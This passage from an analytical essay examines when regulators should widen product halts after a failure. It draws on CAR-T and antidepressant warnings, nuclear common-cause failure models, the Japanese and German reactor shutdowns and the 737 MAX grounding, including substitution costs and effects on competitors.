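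Citeline's *CAR-Ts Getting Boxed Warning On Secondary Malignancies Despite Sponsor Causation Questions* reported that the manufacturers maintained they had no evidence that their products caused the cancers. *Bispecific antibodies and CAR-T cells* makes the related objection that people with B-cell lymphoma, one of the cancers these products treat, already had almost five times the usual risk of a T-cell cancer before CAR-T existed. But their extra risk is about 18 cases per 100,000 a year. At that rate, reaching one case per 1,000 patients would take more than five years, whereas most of the CAR-T cases appeared within a year of treatment.

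Tests for the added gene are better evidence than the number of cases. Laboratories had tested only 19 of the 38 tumours and found that seven consisted of cells with the added gene. The European assessors judged that the therapy had probably contributed to those seven cancers. Five of them occurred in patients treated with the two products that target the protein BCMA, although those products accounted for only nine of the 38 cases. The assessors saw no obvious differences between products, and with so few tests the pattern may be due to chance, but the danger could vary within the class.

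In June 2025 the FDA ended a special safety programme for these therapies but still required manufacturers to study cancers that develop after treatment. That October it added a boxed warning for a severe bowel inflammation to one product, Carvykti (FDA, 2025). The FDA could therefore still act on a single product when it had evidence about that product, even with a class warning in place.

### What the antidepressant warning did

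Even without a halt, a warning can reduce treatment if it frightens patients or doctors. The strongest claims of this effect concern antidepressants. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that in trials with children and adolescents, suicidal thoughts and behaviour were about twice as common on antidepressants as on placebo, although no patient died by suicide. The FDA issued a first advisory in 2003 and announced a boxed warning for all antidepressants in 2004, which took effect in January 2005. In 2007 it extended the warning from under-18s to people up to 24.

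*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. The Hospitalist reported that doctor's visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicides rose abruptly. Soumerai told Healio, in *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024), that the warnings had a "chilling effect" on care.

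One of his team's studies used national records of suicides among people aged 10 to 24. It compared 1990–2002 with 2005–2017 and treated 2003 and 2004 as a transition, according to Psychiatric News. Comparing long periods helps to separate a lasting change from ordinary variation. But the records cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without an antidepressant because of the warning, and the later period also included the 2008 recession and other events.

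Critics have objected to this kind of inference for years. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (Whitely, Raven and Jureidini, 2020) argues that opponents of the warning misleadingly cited ecological studies, which compare totals for whole populations and do not follow individual patients. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs are also a poor measure of suicide attempts, since they include accidents and leave out attempts by other means.

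How far prescribing fell, and for how long, is also in dispute. *Duty to Warn*, a defence of the warning, cites evidence that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years and that more newly diagnosed young people received psychotherapy. If treatment recovered that quickly, the warning is a less convincing explanation for suicides many years later. But prescribing had been rising before the warning, so a return to the old level could still leave it below the earlier trend. One study that allowed for the trend found that prescriptions for depressed young people were 10% below the expected level in mid-2007.

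The evidence that the warning temporarily reduced treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused suicides. It is also unclear whether the warning achieved its main purpose, getting doctors to watch young patients more closely. Soumerai's team found only one study that had measured this, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Frightening patients away from treatment is more dangerous with antidepressants than with painkillers. A patient who stops taking an NSAID may have more pain but avoids the drug's risk to the heart, while one who avoids an antidepressant may remain depressed, which itself increases the risk of suicide.

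## How can a regulator tell whether a fault is shared?

A regulator usually has to estimate whether other products share a fault, because it must decide which products to halt before investigators can settle the question. Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. Reactors have backup equipment for most safety functions, and a backup is useful only if it does not fail together with the equipment it replaces.

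### How much a shared cause adds to the risk

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 10,000. The beta-factor model instead assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures, β (beta), has a cause that disables the other unit too. If each unit fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about:

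βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both generators fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Once one generator has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11%, compared with 1% if the two were independent.

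For most nuclear equipment, β is lower than 0.1. In *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimated from American plant records that about 2% of failure events in a pair of similar components disable both, compared with 4% in older records. Their measure counts events rather than the failures of one unit, so 2% corresponds to a β of 0.02 or about 0.04, depending on how the plant schedules its tests. Even a β of 0.02 makes a double failure three times as likely as it would be if the units failed independently.

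The average covers components that differ widely. The share was about 4% for one group of pumps that failed to start, but 15% for cooling-water intake screens that clogged in extreme conditions. A regulator therefore needs to know what kind of fault it has before it applies a figure from another case.

Nuclear analysts count failures as shared in these figures only if they occur close together, often within about a day. A regulator deciding on a halt needs to know whether other products have the same fault. Every aircraft of a type can have a design fault without two of them crashing on the same day, so the chance that other products have the fault can be much higher than β.

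### What links one failure to the next

Engineers call whatever exposes several units to the same cause of failure a coupling factor. It can be a common design, manufacturer, maintenance procedure or environment. In 1979, some of the DC-10s with cracked pylons had undergone the same maintenance shortcut. At Fukushima Daiichi, the generators were in basements that the same wave flooded. Ideally, a halt covers the products that share the coupling factor, whether or not they have the same model name or maker.

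To tell whether a fault is shared, a regulator must decide how broadly to describe its cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the cause broadly when it assesses how serious a plant owner's mistake was. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives the example of an emergency generator that failed to start because paint had stuck two of its fuel-control rods. Nobody had recently painted the plant's other generator, so the failure looked isolated. But the owner had failed to check that the equipment still worked after maintenance, and this check was required for both generators. On a different schedule, workers might have painted both without checking either.

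In another case, a generator leaked oil because workers had left a plastic shipping plug where a metal cap belonged. The other four generators had metal caps. The NRC still treated the cause as potentially shared, because the owner's system for ordering and inspecting parts had failed, and parts for all five generators went through that system.

Plant owners have often tried to rebut such findings by testing the remaining equipment, but the NRC gives no credit for a passed test when it estimates the risk. Even after one failure, a second from the same cause is unlikely, so the remaining equipment would probably pass whether or not it shared the problem. A passed test is strong evidence against a shared fault only if the fault would probably have made the equipment fail. The older 737s' long record of flights without a door plug problem was strong evidence because a shared fault would probably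 have shown up over that many flights.

The NRC's approach would be too broad as a rule for halts. Almost any failure can be traced to poor checking or purchasing, and almost all of a maker's products depend on the same checks and purchases. A regulator that always traced failures back this far would nearly always find a reason to widen a halt. The NRC itself normally considers only components that back each other up within one system, partly because it lacks data on anything wider. It acknowledges that its estimates can be too high or too low.

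Later work suggests the link weakens between separate installations. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* reviews 341 shared failures at American plants from 1989 to 2021 and finds only ten that affected similar components in more than one reactor at a site. Six of the ten involved strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water. The same ice or aquatic life can clog strainers at neighbouring reactors. For most equipment, the NRC now recommends multiplying the usual estimate of shared failure by 0.1 when the components belong to different reactors.

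That factor is provisional. The database records failures reactor by reactor, so the review may have missed cases in which one cause produced a single failure at each of two reactors. The review also compares reactors on the same site, often of nearly identical design, and gives no figure for products from competing makers. But it supports initially assuming that a rival's product is less likely to share the fault than a second unit of the product that failed, unless the two products have a suspect part, supplier or method in common.

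### When is the risk high enough to widen a halt?

Once a regulator has stopped the product that failed, it must decide whether to stop similar ones. A simple rule is to widen the halt if

p × λ × L > C

where:

- p is the probability that the other products share the fault
- λ (lambda) is the chance of an accident in any month if they do
- L is the loss from an accident
- C is the monthly cost of stopping the other products, including any harm done by their substitutes

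In an invented example, one maker's product has failed and is already off the market. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that competing products share the fault, in which case they have a 5% chance of an accident each month. An accident would cost $10 billion. Widening the halt would therefore avert an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $100 million a month. If stopping the other products costs $300 million a month, the regulator should let them continue.

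Now suppose that one of the competing products fails within a month. The chance of this was 5% if the fault was shared and 0.1% if it was not, so the failure is 50 times as likely under the first explanation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

p = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.93

Widening the halt now averts about $463 million of harm a month, more than it costs. In reality, the second 737 MAX crash and the second leukaemia case in the Paris gene therapy trial changed regulators' beliefs in a similar way.

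The table shows how other evidence would change the result.

| What happens after the first failure | Probability that the fault is shared | Expected loss averted per month | Widen at a cost of $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | $100 million | No |
| One month without an accident | 19% | $96 million | No |
| Twelve months without an accident | 12% | $60 million | No |
| A second failure, very rare without a shared fault (0.1% a month) | 93% | $463 million | Yes |
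| A second failure, less rare without a shared fault (1% a month) | 56% | $278 million | No |

A month without accidents is almost no evidence that a fault isn't shared, because there would probably have been no accident even if it were. The NRC gives little weight to a passed test for the same reason. A second failure is much stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how often such products fail for unrelated reasons. In the last row, the regulator sees the same two failures as in the row above but still should not widen the halt. For a similar reason, a few severe skin reactions could count against one painkiller, while scattered reports of heart attacks proved little.

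The regulator can also apply the rule to each product separately, with a different value of p for each. If one competitor buys the suspect part from the same supplier and another makes its own, the regulator can stop only the first competitor's product.

### What the rule leaves out

In practice, nobody knows p or λ with much confidence, least of all in the days after an accident. It often helps to calculate how high each would have to be to justify widening the halt. In the invented example, widening makes sense only if p is above 60%, so the regulator does not need to know whether p is 10% or 30%. If the monthly chance of an accident were 2% instead of 5%, widening would not be justified even if the fault were certain to be shared. A regulator that knows these thresholds can focus its investigation on the number that could change its decision.

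The size of the loss can be even harder to settle. Pricing an accident at $10 billion assumes that society can pay for it and recover, which may be wrong if many people die or land becomes uninhabitable. The regulator can give such losses extra weight, but with enough weight, the slightest suspicion will justify a halt under the rule. Halts can cause permanent losses too. A child with a fatal immune disease may not survive until a gene therapy trial resumes, and the German reactors shut down in 2011 for what was meant to be three months never restarted.

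The rule also compares costs one month at a time, although information may arrive later. Suppose that in the example a one-month inspection would show for certain whether the fault was shared, and that a repair would take a year. Letting the other products run for the whole year without the inspection would cost up to $1.2 billion in expected accident losses. With the inspection, they would run for the first month at an expected loss of $100 million, then face a 20% chance of an 11-month halt costing $3.3 billion, which adds $660 million to the expected cost. The total is $760 million, so the inspection would be worth several hundred million dollars.

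Stopping all the products during the inspection would cost $300 million and avert $100 million in expected losses, so here it is better to investigate while they run. The answer changes if p is above 60%, or if inspectors can examine the products only while they are stopped. Some evidence can be gathered only if use continues, as in the later trials of nerve growth factor painkillers.

A monthly comparison is also misleading when a quick repair would remove the danger permanently. Thousands of Airbus A320s were stopped for a few hours in 2025, and for most of them, going back to the earlier software removed the suspected danger for good. The right comparison was therefore between the whole cost of the repair and all the accidents it might prevent. The stop would have been hard to justify by the risk in those few hours alone.

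### Do regulators fear accidents more than unnecessary halts?

A regulator might not follow this rule even if it knew all the numbers. Officials who expect to be blamed for accidents, but not much for keeping useful products from people, have a reason to be too cautious. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved and none on its failure to approve one.

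We can use the rule to estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose an agency gives full weight to accidents but counts only a quarter of the harm a halt causes, because the rest falls on people who will never complain to it. In the invented example, the agency would widen the halt whenever p was above 15%, instead of 60%, so it would have stopped every competing product after the first failure.

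The best-known research on this bias concerns drug approval. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. He concluded that patients lost more from going without useful treatments than they gained from avoiding bad ones. The study is weaker evidence about regulators' motives, because officials who conscientiously applied a strict law would also have approved fewer drugs.

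More recent work suggests that the FDA is not consistently too cautious. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strong the evidence for a drug should be to minimise the total harm from both kinds of error. They found the usual standard far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, but somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. A fixed convention that takes little account of the disease explains both results better than fear of approving a bad drug, which would not explain the leniency.

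The harm from caution is sometimes visible. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. The harm from halting an existing product is usually even more visible than the harm from slow approval, because owners and customers know what they have lost. An airline with parked aircraft can list the flights it cancelled, whereas a patient may never learn of a drug that the FDA did not approve.

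Regulators also have a reason to halt too little. An agency that stops a product it has already approved may have to admit that its approval was a mistake. It can also justify waiting on the grounds that the evidence is incomplete, which is nearly always true. The FAA's conduct before the 737 MAX grounding fits this account better than the theory of excessive caution, since the agency let the aircraft keep flying although it had itself forecast further crashes. The FDA also seems, in hindsight, to have acted too narrowly when it treated each company's high-dose gene therapy deaths separately.

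These cases make a general bias towards wide halts unlikely, but they do not show how often regulators halt too narrowly or too widely. Accidents after a narrow halt attract investigations, while an unnecessarily wide halt may leave no evidence that the other products were safe. Regulators seem more likely to act too narrowly after a first accident, when the owners' losses are certain and a shared fault is only suspected. After a second accident, fear of being blamed for a third pushes them towards wider halts.

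## What did broad halts cost, and what replaced the halted products?

The effects of a halt include the benefit or harm done by whatever people use in place of the halted product, which is called the substitution effect. Economists have estimated this effect for the nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany and for the 737 MAX grounding. Prices, deaths and flights are on record in these cases, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so every figure for the harm a halt caused is an estimate.

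### Dearer electricity and colder homes in Japan

Japan's power companies made up most of the lost nuclear output by restarting old plants and importing more coal, gas and oil. In the four years after the earthquake, the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%. The economy ministry put the extra cost at about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national output. The shift added roughly 130 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming Japan generated about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year and each extra megawatt-hour from fossil fuels released half a tonne.

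Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined whether the higher electricity prices caused deaths. Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single supplier, which needed government permission to raise prices. Some regions had got 44% of their electricity from nuclear power and others none, so prices rose unevenly. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose 38% in the Tokyo region and 15% in Chugoku, which had used very little nuclear power.

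The economists used these differences to study Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014, in three steps:

1. When the price rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity. They reacted after one or two months, once they had seen their bills.
2. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C.
3. When electricity cost 10% more, each freezing hour raised the death rate by about a further 0.01%. Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating, so people had probably heated less.

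Neidell and his colleagues then compared the resulting deaths with those from the accident itself.

| Cause of death | Number | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident | 130 in total | Projection from a model |
| Evacuation after the accident | 1,232 by March 2015 | Newspaper's count |
| Cold and dearer electricity, 21 cities | 1,280 in 2011–2014 | Statistical estimate from death records |
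| Cold and dearer electricity, all of Japan | Over 4,500 in 2011–2014 | Extrapolation from the 21 cities |

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) concluded in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an earlier version of the study, that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. This is true only of the extrapolated figure, because the two figures for the accident add up to 1,362, slightly more than the estimate for the 21 cities. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather as those cities and reacts to prices in the same way.

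The estimate for the cities is also uncertain. It may be too high because it attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown, although oil was expensive at the time and prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. On the other hand, the calculation seems to count each year's price rise for that year only, even though prices stayed high afterwards, which would make the estimate too low.

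Much of the total also depends on one northern city, Sapporo. By a rough calculation, it had about 5% of the people in the study but more than half of their exposure to freezing hours. More homes in the north use kerosene or gas heaters, so electricity prices should matter less there. The economists found a similar effect without the northern cities, which supports the finding that higher electricity prices caused some winter deaths, but the number of deaths is less certain.

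Even an exact number would not settle whether the halt was a mistake, because the study did not estimate how much stopping other reactors lowered the risk of another accident.

### Saving electricity in the summer heat

The government also tried to reduce electricity use. In the summer of 2011, large users in the Tokyo area and the north-east had to cut peak use by 15%, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*. Households faced no legal limit, but the government asked them to set air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. By 2012 almost every region had a target for saving electricity in summer.

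*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared how deaths rose in extreme weather in areas with high and low energy-saving targets. It estimated that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly among older people during very hot weather. That is about seven times the yearly cold deaths implied by the extrapolation to all of Japan.

Other evidence makes it plausible that the campaigns contributed to these deaths. In the first summer after the accident, the average air conditioner setting in the Tokyo area and the north-east rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C. He and Tanaka also estimated that the average savings target increased ambulance use for heatstroke by 49% on days with a mean temperature above 30°C. Heatstroke is a more direct sign of too little cooling than total deaths, which can rise for many reasons.

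Price rises explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, He and Tanaka estimate. That may be why Neidell's team, which studied prices, found extra deaths from cold but no clear effect in hot weather. Adding the two studies' totals could count some deaths twice, because regions that had relied more on nuclear power tended to have both larger price rises and higher savings targets.

Some of Japan's 2011 power shortage would have occurred without the halt. *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) notes that the earthquake devastated several power stations. In June 2011, 19 reactors were still running. The halt explains the 2012 shortage much better, because the last reactors had stopped by then.

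How the government managed the shortage also mattered. It exempted hospitals from many of the savings measures but encouraged households in general to use less air conditioning. It could have told older people to keep their homes cool and asked others to save more. If He and Tanaka are right, this might have prevented many of the deaths without restarting any reactors.

Burning the extra fossil fuels could also have caused deaths through air pollution. He and Tanaka found no significant link between the savings targets and pollution, perhaps because the power plants were far from cities or had good filters. But at the average target, their estimate for particle pollution is compatible with an increase of up to about 9%, so it does not rule out deaths from pollution.

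### Coal in Germany

Germany had enough other power plants to avoid a shortage like Japan's, but many of them burned coal. *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, used hourly records from power plants and machine learning to estimate what replaced the closed reactors. Such a model is trained to predict each plant's output under given conditions, then used to estimate what that output would have been if the reactors had stayed open. The economists found that coal-fired plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost output.

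Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha lowered their estimate of the cost between the working paper and the published version. The working paper (2019) put it at about $12 billion a year, or nearly €11 billion at 2019 exchange rates. Over 70% of this came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The published version (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

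The German deaths were estimated less directly than the Japanese ones. Neidell's team and He and Tanaka started from death records, whereas the German figure depends on estimates of which plants ran more, how much pollution they added and how many people it killed. The monetary cost also depends on the value placed on each life, which works out at more than $7 million in the working paper.

The estimate depends on what Germany would have done without the phase-out. With the reactors still running, the new wind and solar plants could have replaced coal, so the closures may have done harm even though renewable power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. Supporters of the phase-out have a stronger argument if the closures prompted Germany to build renewables that it would not otherwise have built, because some of the coal power those renewables replaced should then count as a benefit of the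 phase-out.

The cost of closing the seven oldest reactors also depends on the baseline. They were already close to their limits under the 2002 phase-out law, so closing them cost little compared with following that law, but much more compared with keeping the 2010 extension.

The phase-out also reduced Germany's risk of a nuclear accident and the amount of nuclear waste it produced. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded in the working paper that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below the cost of the phase-out. In the published version, they argued that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

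A rough calculation supports them. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to remove a yearly accident risk of 0.6% to 1.6% to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released very large amounts of radioactivity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi. At that rate, ten reactors, about as many as Germany had closed by the end of 2017, would have a combined risk of only 0.13% a year.

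The closures would therefore make sense on these terms only if German reactors were about 5 to 12 times as dangerous as the world average, or if an accident cost several trillion euros. The first is unlikely, because the safety commission found that German plants were better protected than Fukushima Daiichi. The second depends on how much extra weight people give to a disaster that makes a region uninhabitable. Some people may reasonably accept larger yearly losses to avoid any chance of that, but they should count the deaths from coal among those losses.

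### Older jets in place of the 737 MAX

Airlines replaced the 737 MAX mostly with other aircraft, although they also cancelled flights. Air Canada used larger aircraft and leased others, according to Centre for Aviation's *737 MAX grounding hits North American airlines' high season*. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 WestJet expected to cover about 75% of its planned MAX flights with other aircraft. AFAR reported that US airlines would operate about 200 fewer flights a day than planned in the peak summer season, a loss of around 35,000 seats a day. These figures reflect the airlines' plans and expectations, not the flights they actually operated.

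Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, used tracking data on flights within the United States in 2018 and 2019 and found that airlines mostly replaced the grounded 737 MAX by making more use of aircraft they already had. The older 737 burned about 32% more fuel per seat than the MAX, and the older Airbus A320 burned 14% more.

Fares rose only slightly. On routes where an airline had used the MAX, its average fare rose by about $1.85, or a little under 1%, compared with other routes. The effect differed greatly between airlines:

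| Airline | Share of flying by MAX on the routes where it used it | Replacement aircraft | Effect on average fares there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 10% | Older 737s only, with few to spare | Up about $4, or 1.7% |
| American | 21% | Several types, with more to spare | No clear rise |
| United | 17% | Several types, with more to spare | No clear rise |

Southwest's fare increase was about five times its extra fuel cost, which suggests that the shortage of aircraft raised fares more than fuel use did. Across the three airlines, the increase was largest in the first full quarter after the grounding and fell by almost half in the next two.

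The estimates of fuel use are less convincing. The statistical model estimates that a Southwest flight used 0.35 gallons more per seat for every 100 kilometres when it switched from the MAX to an older aircraft. But the older 737 burns only 0.19 gallons more than the MAX over that distance, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between the routes. An earlier version of the paper (Divakaruni and Navarro Sarmiento, 2024) put the extra carbon emissions each quarter at the equivalent of 104,720 cars. The 2025 version omits this figure from its abstract and conclusions.

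The timing also helped airlines. Air traffic was growing more slowly than they had expected, and *Grounding the 737 Max Eases Turbulence for Airlines*, a BloombergQuint opinion column, suggested that losing the MAX helped them avoid having too many seats. The fare study ends in December 2019, so it covers less than half of the grounding and leaves out the pandemic, which soon left airlines with far more aircraft than they needed. A grounding of the same length in a busy period might have cost passengers more.

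### Did passengers switch to more dangerous transport?

Driving is much more dangerous than flying over the same distance, so the grounding could have caused more deaths if many passengers drove instead. No good study seems to show that this happened. Divakaruni and Navarro did not examine other forms of transport, but they found that fares rose more on routes of more than about 800 kilometres than on shorter ones. Fares therefore rose less where driving was a realistic alternative.

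Even a fairly large shift to cars would probably have caused few deaths. Suppose US airlines lost 35,000 seats a day for a year, would have filled 82% of them, and a tenth of those passengers drove about 1,040 kilometres instead. At roughly one death per 300 million kilometres travelled in a car, about four people would die that year. If all the passengers drove, about 36 would die. By comparison, each of the two MAX crashes killed more than 150 people.

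### What made the substitutes harmful?

In these cases, halts may have done the most harm when people had to go without the product and had nothing to replace it. Japan had too little spare generating capacity to replace its reactors in the summer of 2012, so people used less air conditioning. Patients who stopped taking antidepressants after the FDA's warnings may have faced a similar problem if they received no other treatment. American and United, by contrast, had spare aircraft to replace the MAX, and their average fares did not clearly rise.

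Spare capacity does not help much if the substitute is dangerous. Germany could replace its reactors quickly, but coal plants cause deaths in normal operation, while a reactor endangers the public mainly in a rare accident. Neidell's team cites research that found particle pollution also rose in the United States when nuclear plants closed after the Three Mile Island accident. The older 737s that replaced the MAX burned more fuel, but they lacked the software that caused the crashes.

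A longer halt gives people time to find better substitutes, but it also prolongs any harm the substitutes cause. By 2016 the Japanese government no longer needed to ask for electricity savings, although only a few reactors had returned to service. This suggests that a slower shutdown, with time to add other power plants first, might have avoided much of the harm from saving electricity. In Germany, the harm from coal smoke recurs every year in which the closed reactors would otherwise have replaced coal.

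A wider halt usually leaves worse substitutes, because it also stops the products most similar to the one that failed. When the 737 MAX was grounded, airlines could replace it with other modern airliners. If the FAA had grounded every 737, Southwest would have had no aircraft left, because it flew only 737s. Japan and Germany had to replace much of their nuclear power with other sources of electricity.

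## Who gained when one maker was halted and its rivals were not?

When a regulator halts one maker's product but not its rivals', customers, orders or investment may move to those rivals, a shift known as competitive displacement. Investors seemed to expect this after the second 737 MAX crash. BusinessDay reported that Boeing's shares fell 11% in two days, cutting its market value by more than $26 billion, while shares in its European rival Airbus reached a record.

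Airbus had little spare capacity to build more aircraft, so it could not take over most of the business Boeing lost. In the drug industry, where competing products often work in the same way, one maker's trouble has sometimes hurt its rivals too.

### What Boeing lost and Airbus gained

Airbus already led the market for single-aisle airliners, which include the 737 and the A320. Airbus and Boeing usually split this market about equally, but by May 2019 Airbus had 60%, according to Dawn's *Why Airbus isn’t pouncing on Boeing’s 737 MAX turmoil* (2019). The grounding was then only seven weeks old, so it cannot explain much of that lead.

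The effect of the grounding is easiest to isolate in 2019, before the pandemic reduced air travel. Airbus overtook Boeing that year as the largest maker of passenger jets, according to News Quantified. But airlines could not take delivery of new MAXs, so Airbus could have moved ahead without winning any extra customers. In 2020 the pandemic cut demand for both companies' aircraft, and Airbus warned that its survival was at risk.

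Boeing's deliveries have still not returned to their 2018 level. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018, 528 in 2023, 348 in 2024 and 600 in 2025, according to Aviation News' *Boeing delivers 600 planes in 2025*. From 2023 to 2025, it delivered about 940 fewer aircraft than it would have at its 2018 pace. The grounding was over by then, and the drop in 2024 came from a strike and the FAA's limit on 737 production after the door plug accident.

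Boeing's recovery in 2025 is a rough test of whether customers were moving between Boeing and Airbus. The table compares figures from Boeing (2025) and Boeing (2026) with those in AeroMorning's *Airbus reports 793 commercial aircraft deliveries in 2025*.

| Deliveries | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 265 | 447 | +182 |
| Airbus A320 family | 602 | 607 | +5 |
| All Boeing airliners | 348 | 600 | +252 |
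| All Airbus airliners | 766 | 793 | +27 |

Boeing delivered 182 more 737s than the year before, while Airbus's A320 deliveries hardly changed. This suggests that deliveries depended mainly on how many aircraft each company could build. Boeing's share of the two families' combined deliveries rose from 31% to 42%, close to its 2019 share of about 40%, although the 2019 figure may refer to orders rather than deliveries. Boeing delivered 243 aircraft from the 737 family in the first half of 2026 (Boeing, 2026).

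Orders are a better measure of what customers want, because a company can accept an order years before it builds the aircraft. Boeing won more orders than Airbus in 2018 but didn't do so again until 2025, when it won 1,175 to Airbus's 1,000, Manufacturing Dive reported. Airbus's six-year lead is consistent with the grounding having moved some orders from Boeing to Airbus. But those years also included the pandemic and the door plug accident, and the figures cover aircraft of every size. Boeing's return to first place makes it unlikely that the grounding permanently drove many airlines away.

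Boeing's losses are much clearer. The grounding cost it more than $20 billion, including compensation to airlines. Adding the drop in its market value in March 2019 would count the same costs twice, because share prices fall when investors expect such costs. At one point in 2024 Boeing was worth $112 billion, about $24 billion less than Airbus and the widest gap up to then, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing’s calamities push stock to its widest gap with Airbus ever*. By then investors were also reacting to that year's accidents.

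### Why airlines waited for Boeing

Boeing and Airbus together had roughly 90% of the commercial aircraft market (Fortune, 2024), so an airline that gave up on one had to join the queue for the other. At the end of 2025, Airbus had 8,754 aircraft on order, or 11 years of production at that year's rate (Airbus, 2026). Some customers can get aircraft sooner, for example by leasing them, but for most the wait would have been far longer than the 20-month MAX grounding.

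Production capacity also limited what Airbus could gain after the door plug accident. In Fortune's *Why Airbus won't expand its lead on Boeing even as its biggest rival stumbles*, an aviation consultant called Airbus's ability to exploit Boeing's troubles "very limited" because Airbus was already building aircraft as fast as it could.

Training made switching harder still. A 737 pilot needs a separate qualification to fly the A320, whereas Boeing had designed the MAX so that 737 pilots could move to it with very little training. Southwest, which flew only 737s, would have had to retrain pilots and mechanics and run two kinds of aircraft for years. A few of Boeing's customers publicly courted Airbus in 2019, but people in the industry saw this partly as a way to get better terms from Boeing, Dawn reported.

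Airbus also had reasons not to want Boeing to fall too far behind. An aircraft maker's costs depend heavily on how many aircraft it builds, and one consultant told Dawn that Boeing could not accept less than 40% of the market. If the MAX failed, Boeing would have to take a drastic step such as launching a new aircraft, and Airbus would have to respond. Neither company was ready for that, since the next big advances in materials, engines and cockpit automation were still some way off. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the crisis was "not good for aviation" and played down the idea that it would bring new business.

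### When rivals lose too

Airbus was fortunate that nobody suspected its aircraft of having the same fault. When a danger might extend to competing products, their makers can lose customers or face stricter rules. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, for example, warnings were added to its competitors' painkillers.

Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied drug recalls from just before Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. News of dangerous side effects lowered the share prices of the drugs' makers and of the industry as a whole. The economists considered several explanations:

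- If patients had lost trust in medicines generally, sales of other drugs should have fallen, but the announcements had no effect on them.
- If investors had come to see drugs as a riskier business everywhere, European companies should have suffered too. The share prices of those that sold little in the United States did not react.
- If recalls always hurt competitors, the same thing should have happened later. In the 1970s and 1980s only the makers of the recalled drugs lost value.

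The remaining explanation is that investors expected the recalls to lead to stricter rules that would make testing more expensive for every company selling in the United States. The evidence for this is indirect, but the explanation fits all three results. If it is right, a halt on one product can impose costs on the whole industry even when no regulator widens the halt.

Later research found that patients sometimes turn away from competing drugs as well. *Spillover effects of prescription drug withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2008) used a national survey of Americans' medical care to study six classes of drugs in which one drug left the market between 1997 and 2001. The results differed between classes, but there was stronger evidence that the remaining drugs lost patients than that they gained them. This need not contradict the earlier study, because suspicion could spread more easily to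 drugs that treat the same conditions as the withdrawn one than to medicines in general.

### How shared technology changes the response

A drug developer faces a similar question when a competitor's trial fails. With one competitor fewer, its own drug would earn more if it succeeded. But if both drugs work in the same way, the failure also makes success less likely. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, sets out this trade-off in a model. In simplified form, the competitor's failure makes the developer's project more valuable only if

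p₁V₁ > p₀V₀

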